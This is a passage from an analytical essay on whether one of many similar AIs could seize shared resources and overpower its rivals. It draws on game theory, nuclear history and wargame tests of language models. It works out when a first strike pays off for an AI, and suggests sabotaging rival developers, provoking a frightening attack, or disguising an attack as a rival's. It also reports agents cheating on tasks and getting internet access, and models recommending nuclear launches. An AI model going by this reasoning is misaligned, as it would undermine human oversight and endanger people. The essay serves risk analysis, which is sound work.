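These figures assume that doubling an AI's resources doubles their value to it. If value rises only with the square root of resources, an AI that would lose its whole share if it failed needs a 22% chance of success instead of 5% for striking first to be worthwhile. If its present share gives it nine-tenths of the value it would get from having all the resources, it needs a 90% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest building AIs with goals for which additional resources add less and less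 value.

They also think that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. Suppose an attack would succeed 80% of the time for an AI in the lead and 10% of the time for one that has fallen behind. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind has a 45% chance of success, which is too low to justify an attack in the case shown in the third row of the table. It also has more reason to build a defense, because a rival may already be preparing to attack it. Each additional rival strengthens both effects.

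### Two AIs deciding whether to wait

So far, the value of not attacking has been fixed. In practice it depends on what the rivals do. The table sets out titotal's example of two AIs that can betray each other, with the payoffs to the AI making the choice:

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 50 | 10 |
| It strikes | 51 | 20 |

Both AIs end up striking, although the temptation to betray a peaceful rival is only a single point.

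Now suppose a small penalty lowers the reward for a surprise attack from 51 to 49. If each AI expects the other to wait, neither gains by striking, so mutual waiting is stable. But mutual striking is stable too, because an AI that expects an attack still prefers 20 to 10. If q is the chance that the other waits, waiting is better when

50q + 10(1 − q) > 49q + 20(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 10/11, or about 91%. An AI that is 85% sure of its rival's peaceful intentions should still strike. If the penalty is larger and a surprise attack brings only 40, the AI needs to be just over 50% sure. A small penalty makes peace possible, but a large one makes it much less fragile.

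Peace is harder to keep with nineteen rivals if an attack by any one of them would be equally harmful. To be 91% sure that none will strike, an AI must be about 99.5% sure of each, assuming they decide independently.

Trading partners often keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. That may not work here, as Fearon's example of two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows. Each would prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbors, neither can plan to punish a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. An AI that could restore itself from a protected backup could still punish its attacker.

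### Whether waiting makes an AI stronger

An AI may also delay an attack because it expects a better chance later. titotal models this choice for AIs that must first defeat humanity and then one another. In the model, an AI's overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competing AIs, adjusted for their strength. Both its chance of defeating humanity and the number of competitors grow over time, so the AI has to decide whether its own abilities are improving faster than the competition is growing.

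Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of competitors starts at one and grows by half every year. Its overall chance of success rises from 1% to nearly 7% after six and a half years, by which point it is certain to defeat humanity. Waiting longer would only add competitors, so it should attack then. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so the best time to attack is the first day, even though the attempt has a 99% chance of failing.

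Weak AIs may be more dangerous than their abilities suggest, because an AI that improves slowly gains nothing by waiting and might attack despite poor odds. An AI might also do this if its developer is about to replace it with a version that has different goals. titotal expects such pressures to produce many failed attacks, which would warn people long before any AI was strong enough to win.

An AI worried about new competitors could also try to delay them. It might sabotage other developers, or arrange for a rival to carry out a limited attack that frightens people into restricting AI. In titotal's example, such a plan doubles the AI's final chance of success if it takes effect after three years, but comes too late to help if it takes six.

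The case for an early strike depends on the assumption that an AI gets nothing unless it defeats everyone else. titotal imagines AIs that each want to use the whole universe for one purpose, such as making paperclips. If an AI could instead keep its one-twentieth share under a reliable agreement, a 1% chance of winning everything would be a bad trade. A believable alternative to fighting matters most for the AIs that are falling behind.

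### Fear of being struck first

Two AIs might fight even though both would prefer peace. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether small fears could multiply, with each side becoming more afraid because the other was afraid. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

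In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance, P, of attacking by mistake or irrationally. A side that holds back can expect (1 − P) − 0.5P, and a side that attacks can expect 0.5(1 − P). Holding back is better if the other side's P is below 50%.

Schelling found no multiplying effect between two calculating opponents who both know these chances. If each side's chance of attacking by mistake is below 50%, neither decides to attack, and the only danger is the original risk of a mistaken attack. If either side's chance is above 50%, both attack at once. With nineteen rivals, each with the same independent chance of attacking by mistake, the combined risk would pass 50% when each one's chance reached about 3.6%.

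Fear can multiply when it makes a mistake more likely, for example if the householder and the burglar become more likely to fire as they get more nervous. Schelling showed that perfectly calm opponents can have the same problem if they rely on imperfect warning systems, which may miss a real attack or identify seagulls as enemy aircraft. A country that fears an attack will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its opponent then has more to fear and does the same.

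Rivals could respond faster to a first mover by using a system that automatically disables a suspicious AI within seconds. This may stop a real seizure, but it may also start a war over a software fault. Both sides would be safer if they waited for better evidence, but neither can easily check whether the other's system is set to wait. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's warning system, or make its own forces less able to attack by surprise.

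Having more than two sides adds dangers. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that provokes a war between two others. One of twenty AIs could disguise its attack as another's and let its rivals weaken each other. Identifying an attacker reliably therefore matters as much as responding quickly.

### When no bargain can keep the peace

War wastes resources, so there should usually be some division that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon worked out when the advantage of striking first makes such a division impossible to keep. In his model, two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is x. A wins with probability f if it strikes first and s if B does. War reduces A's payoff by c and B's by d.

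A can expect f − c from striking first, so it keeps the peace only if

x ≥ f − c

If B strikes first, it wins with probability 1 − s and can expect 1 − s − d. B keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least that much, which means

x ≤ s + d

No value of x meets both conditions if f − c is greater than s + d, or

f − s > c + d

The left side is the advantage of striking first, and the right side is the combined losses from war. If A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when B does, the advantage is 0.3.

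| Cost of war to each side | Least that A will accept | Most that B will leave A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No stable division |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Any share for A from 0.5 to 0.6 |

In the first case, both sides would still prefer some agreements to war, but one of them would always gain by breaking the agreement. In the second case, the losses from war have become too great for it to be worth starting, even though nobody has become more trustworthy. Protected backups and independent suppliers could also help by making a victim harder to disable, which would reduce the advantage of striking first.

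Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. In July 1914, European leaders thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they did not conclude that one of them would have to attack no matter what they agreed. They had been at peace for years with the same military technology. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving less room for agreement. His argument is less reassuring for AIs, because a newly discovered flaw in shared software could suddenly create a large first-strike advantage.

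A technology that favors attackers does not always make war more likely. If it makes both total victory and total defeat more common, without improving the odds of whoever strikes first, an AI that cares mainly about survival has more reason to avoid fighting.

Rivals that expect a seizure can also attack before it happens. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a two-round bargaining model to show how expected changes in power cause wars. The paper is about conflict between AIs and people, but its reasoning also applies to AIs with conflicting goals.

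Suppose two AIs divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds, and a war would destroy a tenth of them. The winner of a war in the first round keeps what is left in both rounds. One AI has an 80% chance of winning now but expects only a 10% chance in the next round because the other is about to make a large gain. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.44. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.19 in the second, so the other AI cannot offer enough to prevent a war. If the declining AI's chance of winning now were only 50%, war would be worth 0.9 to it, and they could reach a deal.

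Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over things that themselves bring power. A shared resource such as computing power could be one of these things, and an AI could seize it in minutes. This gives a first mover a strong reason to prepare in secret. If its rivals see it preparing, they may attack first, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

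Secrecy may lead rivals to underestimate an opponent and reject a reasonable deal. If two AIs each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, each expects fighting to be worth 54% of the prize. No division can give them both that much. Fearon gives the example of the war of 1904, before which Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct this mistake without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI with a secret method of attack would face the same problem, since its rivals would fix the weakness the attack relied on as soon as the AI revealed it.

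Goldstein therefore recommends measuring AI abilities more accurately to prevent war. This seems to contradict the earlier proposal, in the paper with Kirk-Giannini, to keep AIs unsure of who is ahead. But the effect of accurate information depends on whether AIs can make and keep agreements. It helps them find an agreement if they can, but otherwise the strongest AI mainly learns that it is safe to attack.

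Agreements usually last only if someone can punish those who break them. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, countries punish a treaty violator by cutting trade and military cooperation with it. This threat may not restrain a country that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage. A first-mover AI that expected complete victory would likewise have little reason to fear sanctions, because the other AIs would have no power left to impose them.

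### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It was a first mover that expected to lose its lead, and some people urged it to use that lead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. The American government proposed such control in 1946 but did not attack when the Soviet Union refused.

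One explanation is that an attack would probably not have been decisive. The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe.

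American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In the two-round model, an AI attacks early only if it expects a large loss of power soon, and the United States did not expect one.

A third explanation is that Americans did not want such a war. The country had just demobilized millions of soldiers, and many of its leaders thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. The United States was also doing well without a war. With more than a quarter of the world's output, it had much more to lose than an AI with a twentieth.

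Events after 1949 suggest that the small number of bombs was not the only reason the United States did not strike first. By 1950 it had around 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about five. American officials discussed preventive war several times in the following years and rejected it, although they knew by then that their monopoly was over and their arsenal could do far more damage than in 1947. Moral objections, fear for Europe and satisfaction with their position are all possible reasons, but the historical record does not make clear how much each mattered.

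The US nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows that a first mover will not always strike when it has a temporary advantage. But it is one case, involving an elected government whose opponent had a huge army close to its allies. It is weak evidence about an AI that has no voters to answer to, no allies within reach of its enemies and only a small share of the world's resources.

### Nuclear retaliation as an obstacle

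A first mover today would face several nuclear powers. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Any of their governments could threaten an AI's data centers, power stations and human backers if it believed the AI was about to take permanent control of the world. The AI might have copies in many countries, but the large sites it would need to run millions of chips are easy to find.

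A threat to start a nuclear war over stolen computing power may be hard to believe, since carrying it out would be disastrous for everyone. Schelling explained how a threat can still work if neither side fully controls what happens. A government can put its forces on alert or begin a limited conflict, which creates a risk of a larger war that nobody has chosen. In the last row of the first table, a 9% risk of the worst outcome is enough to deter an AI that is otherwise certain to win.

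Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let the victim retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* lists undermining these forces as one way the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, track missile launchers on land, or break into the systems that send launch orders.

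The main argument against such an attack is that it has to work almost perfectly the first time. A single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, it destroys all ten only 60% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it succeeds 90% of the time, still slightly below the 91% in the table. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the full attack without alerting the target.

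The chances might not be independent, however. A new way of seeing through seawater could reveal every submarine, and one flaw in a communications system could block every launch order. But the defenders could also use AI to design decoys, repair software and hide their weapons better, or they might build more missiles. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that they could disable a major nuclear power's forces in one attack, so nuclear retaliation remains a serious obstacle for now.

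A nuclear threat protects some rivals much better than others. A company without a nuclear-armed government behind it cannot make one. Even a nuclear power might not use one to stop an AI that took unclaimed sunlight a little at a time. A government that feared losing its weapons could also order its forces to launch at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

### What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

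In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when a first strike is possible. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

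In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, the models threatened strategic attacks, which are aimed at an enemy's homeland. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. Payne's main text attributes two of these cases to the game's accidents, although some footnotes describe them as choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender.

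GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost every game without one, and its restraint encouraged opponents to push harder. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. This resembles titotal's argument that an AI is more likely to attack when waiting means certain defeat. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of limited time from that of the story.

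After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. When two copies of Claude played each other, they generally believed each other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended after seven turns. If AIs behaved this way in a real conflict, even a believable threat of retaliation might not stop a first mover.

There are good reasons not to read these results so literally. The models had nothing at stake beyond the game. Some instructions described a leader as unpredictable or a country as a declining power, and one included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so it is unsurprising that models talked about closing opportunities in every game about a rising and a declining power. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now well behind the best models.

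A later experiment is closer to the American monopoly, because only one side has nuclear weapons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Each model made one decision, in the last round of a contest over resources. In the most revealing scenario, the country already had 55% of the resources and its opponent had 10%, so it was going to win anyway. The table shows how often each model still recommended a launch in 30 runs with English instructions.

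| Model | Launches when already winning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% each |

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on how often Claude Sonnet launched. Its launch rate was 40% with English instructions and zero with Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the instructions in English and told the model to write out its analysis, the rate was 93% if the analysis was in English and 37% if it was in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

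Touchent designed the test so that launching was always the best move under the rules. Touchent did not mention civilians in the instructions and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear war. The launch rates therefore measure how models play a game with no moral content in its rules, and the same models might refuse to help with a real attack.

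The differences between models, which are more informative than the rates themselves, suggest that AIs of similar ability can make opposite choices in the same position. A balance of power among twenty AIs depends on the restraint of the least cautious one, so we learn little from the average. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of being willing to strike when it saw an opportunity, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty was willing.

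## Putting the estimates together into a probability

An AI that is willing to strike still fails if there is too little to seize, if its rivals respond in time or if enough of them join forces. A reader can estimate the chance that one AI overpowers the rest by giving each of these conditions a probability. Two people who reach different estimates can then compare their probabilities to see which conditions they disagree about.

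### A chain of four conditions

The six estimates fit into four conditions:

1. An AI can seize enough to outweigh its rivals, either at once or by growing from what it takes.
2. It can put its gains to use before the rivals respond.
3. The rivals fail to unite against it.
4. Some AI tries.

The overall probability is the product of the four estimates, as long as each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. That assumption can change an estimate a lot. For example, someone might give rivals a 70% chance of uniting because they would probably have months to talk. But the third condition matters only if the first mover has already outpaced their response, and in most of those cases they would have had little time to talk. The chance that they fail to unite could then be well above 30%.

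The table works through two sets of purely illustrative values.

| Condition | Lower set | Chance so far | Higher set | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can seize enough | 0.5 | 50% | 0.8 | 80% |
| It beats the response | 0.3 | 15% | 0.7 | 56% |
| Rivals fail to unite | 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.6 | 34% |
| Some AI tries | 0.3 | about 1% | 0.6 | about 20% |

The results differ about 15-fold, although each value in the higher set is less than two and a half times its counterpart in the lower set. Two people who disagree moderately about every condition can therefore reach very different answers. They will learn more by comparing their values for each condition than by arguing about whether the final probability is 1% or 20%.

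The chain of estimates is also conditional on a world with twenty AIs of similar strength. Someone who gives such a world a 50% chance would halve the result.

### Whether any of the twenty would try

A single willing AI is enough to meet the fourth condition. If each of the twenty has an independent 2% chance of trying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If they are copies that decide alike, that chance stays near 2%. With the lower set of values for the other three conditions, the overall probability is 1.5% for independent AIs and 0.09% for copies.

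Real AIs would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the twenty AIs run on five underlying models, and AIs with the same model always decide alike. Then there are only five separate decisions, and the chance that at least one AI tries is about 10%.

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that agents from one company influence one another but don't all act alike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, describes agents at OpenAI that debated, pressured one another and chose leaders while coordinating to cheat on tasks and get internet access. Yet only about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

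Sometimes a person, rather than an AI, would decide whether to strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the head of an institution could have an AI workforce loyal to that person alone, and that AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. We would then need to estimate the chance that this person would choose to strike. If AIs at several companies were secretly loyal to the same person, they would not be rivals, and the apparent balance of power between them would not be real.

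The 2% also needs a time period. If each AI has an independent 2% chance per year of trying, the chance that at least one tries within ten years is 98%. If the AIs are copies that decide alike, it is 18%. But the other three conditions have to hold in the year of the attempt, and an AI that tries too early may only warn the others.

Willingness depends partly on what AIs and their owners believe about the other conditions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated AI program. The first to succeed gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country still has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

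(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.3, A is 100 and c is 10. If the countries think coming second is worth only 20, the left side is 16 and both accelerate. If they think it is worth 80, the left side is 4 and mutual caution becomes stable, though mutual acceleration is also stable. The two cases differ only in how much the countries think coming second is worth.

The model concerns a race to develop AI, but the same reasoning applies to a race for resources. Overestimating the first mover's advantage could make an attempt more likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage as a serious security risk for the United States. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, which should make an attack both less likely to succeed and less tempting.

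### Three scenarios

The values in the next table are also illustrative. They show how the weakest condition changes with the resource.

| Condition | Chips within days | Industry over years | Race into space |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can seize enough | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| It beats the response | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Rivals fail to unite | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Some AI tries | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| All four | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.75% |

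In a rapid seizure of computing power, the main difficulty is getting enough chips. An AI with as much computing power as today's biggest user would have to take over a quarter of the pool from a few well-defended companies, or else disable most of its rivals' chips. If it managed this, it would have a fair chance of beating the response, because the seizure might take minutes, but it would still have to do something lasting before the owners cut the power. The rivals would have little time to organize, though the cloud companies would have strong reasons to help them. Few AIs might try, since this would be an open attack on some of the world's largest companies.

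An industrial expansion has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Sunlight and land are plentiful, and an AI or its owner could begin by building factories legally and for profit, perhaps with no plan to overpower anyone. Rivals might find it hard to agree on when growth had become a threat, especially while they were buying the leader's cheap goods. The weak point is that the first doubling would take years with today's industry, so rivals could build their own factories in that time.

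This result depends heavily on how fast machines can copy themselves. If factories doubled every month, a head start of about four months would be enough. Changing the second value from 10% to 60% to reflect this would raise the final result from 2.9% to about 17%. Someone who gives such speeds a one-in-five chance would put the industrial scenario at about 6%.

A race into space offers the most to seize, but an early launch has limited use if the others follow. The first mover has to keep most of the resources to itself, which is why the first value is only 50%. Its equipment would be visible and exposed while the first mover was still weak. A blockade would also threaten all nineteen rivals and their governments at once, giving them a clear reason to unite. An attempt may still be fairly likely, since the early steps would look peaceful and take nothing from anyone.

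If the three scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. It could be as low as 2.9% if the other two succeed only in worlds where the industrial expansion also succeeds. These totals leave out the possibility that an AI combines scenarios. For example, an AI that first disabled its rivals' chips would face a much slower response when it began to build factories, so the 10% in the industrial column would no longer apply.

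### What forecasters and skeptics expect

People who expect AI research to accelerate soon think this scenario is becoming more urgent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

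Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Their simple extrapolations now have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

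A faster pace makes a lead of a few weeks matter more, which could raise the second value in the chain. But Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would give the leader another strong rival. So their forecast is better evidence about when the contest might begin than about whether anyone would win it.

The same group's forecasts have shifted within months and erred in both directions, which is a reason to put a date on any estimate that uses them. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later revised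 this figure to about 75%.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to improve quickly, but think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and on long, messy ones. In their first test of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

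Building an industrial empire is a long, messy task, so their view supports a low second value in the industrial scenario. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would keep rivals close to the leader. But slow institutions hold back defenders too. If organizational delays halved the chance of beating the response, from 10% to 5%, but doubled the chance that rivals fail to unite, from 40% to 80%, the result would stay at 2.9%. An AI that ignored permits and safety rules might gain from the delays if its rivals obeyed them.

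The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that being first would bring a large military advantage. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception and a huge risk. Had the French and British recognized the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. A brilliant AI could choose the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

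Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and an army that relies on machines has to keep replacing the ones it loses. Weisiger accepts that AI could be much better than people at finding software flaws, but points out that it would have no reliable way into computers with no outside connection. Military victory might not bring control either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

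Weisiger mostly compares an army that has advanced AI with a modern army that lacks it. A first mover among twenty equal AIs doesn't have that advantage, so his argument should be stronger in that case. Someone convinced by it might lower the second value in the chip scenario from 40% to 10%, which would cut the result to about 0.4%. The argument is weaker against an AI that takes unclaimed resources without fighting anyone. The lesson of Iraq also may not apply, since an AI with enough robots would not need a cooperative population.

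Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a shorter chain to describe how other countries might see the United States. A rival government may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the government gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the chance of such a threat at 12.5%. Patell and Guest argue that even modest reassurance might then be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war, meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later.

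They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, and report that a forthcoming study by Coates finds it unlikely. Their standard is demanding because the leader has to reduce the harm from retaliation to an acceptable level and keep its position indefinitely.

### Published probabilities

No published forecast or survey appears to estimate the chance that one of many similar AIs overpowers the rest by seizing shared resources. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post shared from Forethought's newsletter, gives the closest figure, which is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

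The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Most of the risk involves a head of government, such as an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with an AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

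These numbers cannot replace the chain because they include coups and alliances that need no seizure of shared resources, and they exclude AIs that act against their owners. They also depend on two large assumptions, that superintelligence arrives this century and that it is reliably controlled. If the first had an 80% chance and the second a 50% chance given the first, the 23% would fall to about 9%.

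A group of 24 people may also be several actors rather than one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the more hopeful ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which power passes to between ten and a hundred technology leaders and American officials who are too divided to form a crushing dictatorship. Power is extremely concentrated in that ending, but several people each keep some of it.

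*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 experts. The survey asked how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Of the respondents, 46% answered two or three, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

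The survey did not ask whether one actor would take control, but the number of actors affects the chain. Having fewer competitors makes a seizure easier, since the first mover among three equal AIs needs to gain just over 1 unit to outweigh the others combined, compared with just over 18 units among twenty. It also makes an attempt less likely. If each AI has an independent 2% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 33% with twenty AIs but 6% with three. More than 80% of the experts also expected international rules on AI to remain poorly coordinated, which is weak evidence for a higher third value.

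### Common errors

Many alarming claims count a whole pool of resources as if the first mover could seize all of it. They usually give a large total, such as the sun's entire output, but no estimate of how long the AI would have before the others act or how much it could use in that time. In the earlier example, the AI needed 18 units from a pool of 30 but could take only 6 in time.

Another mistake is to compare the leader only with its closest rival, as in "twice as powerful as its nearest competitor". At present, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. If the others' output stayed the same, a country with a quarter would have to triple its output to match all of them combined, and a company with 1% would have to grow 99-fold, which takes between six and seven doublings. The opposite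 mistake is to count all nineteen rivals as opponents when some of them would stand aside.

AIs with equal test scores can also differ in strength. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, whose R1 model seemed to match the best American ones in early 2025. Two developers may have equally good models while one has far more chips, customers and money. Anyone who calls the AIs "evenly matched" should therefore compare what they control as well as how well they think.

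Multiplying the four values is wrong if the person estimated each one separately and the same cause affects several of them. In an 80,000 Hours interview about extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar worried that society might no longer be able to understand what is happening, because change is too fast or powerful people deliberately create confusion. Confusion would slow the response and make it harder for rivals to unite.

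If someone thinks the lower and higher sets of values are equally likely, depending on how confused the world is, the overall probability is the average of 1.35% and 20.16%, or about 11%. Averaging the two values for each condition before multiplying gives only 6.6%. The error can be much larger with more conditions. For example, an attack with a 95% chance of succeeding against each of nineteen rivals has a 38% chance of succeeding against them all if the outcomes are independent, but a 95% chance if it either works against every rival or fails against every rival.

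Dependence between the estimates can also lower the probability. An AI that takes more resources is more likely to have enough to overpower its rivals, but also more likely to alarm them. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own model, where a larger prize does not change the risk. They add that the second mover may also have an advantage, because it can learn from the first.

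A forecaster can easily count willingness twice. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes the political will to act in its definition of a decisive advantage, so multiplying an estimate based on that definition by the chance that an AI would try discounts twice for the possibility that it won't. Splitting one condition into several can also make the result too low if each part gets a middling probability out of habit. Four conditions at 50% each give about 6%, while eight give about 0.4%, even if the extra four describe nothing new.

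A percentage in a study may not be a probability of the event. The share of Sytsma's simulations that ended in extreme dominance depends on the range of inputs he chose. The 46% in the survey is the share of experts who expected two or three leading actors, and each of them may have been quite unsure. A percentage of model runs or respondents can inform one of the four values, but it cannot be used as the resulting probability.
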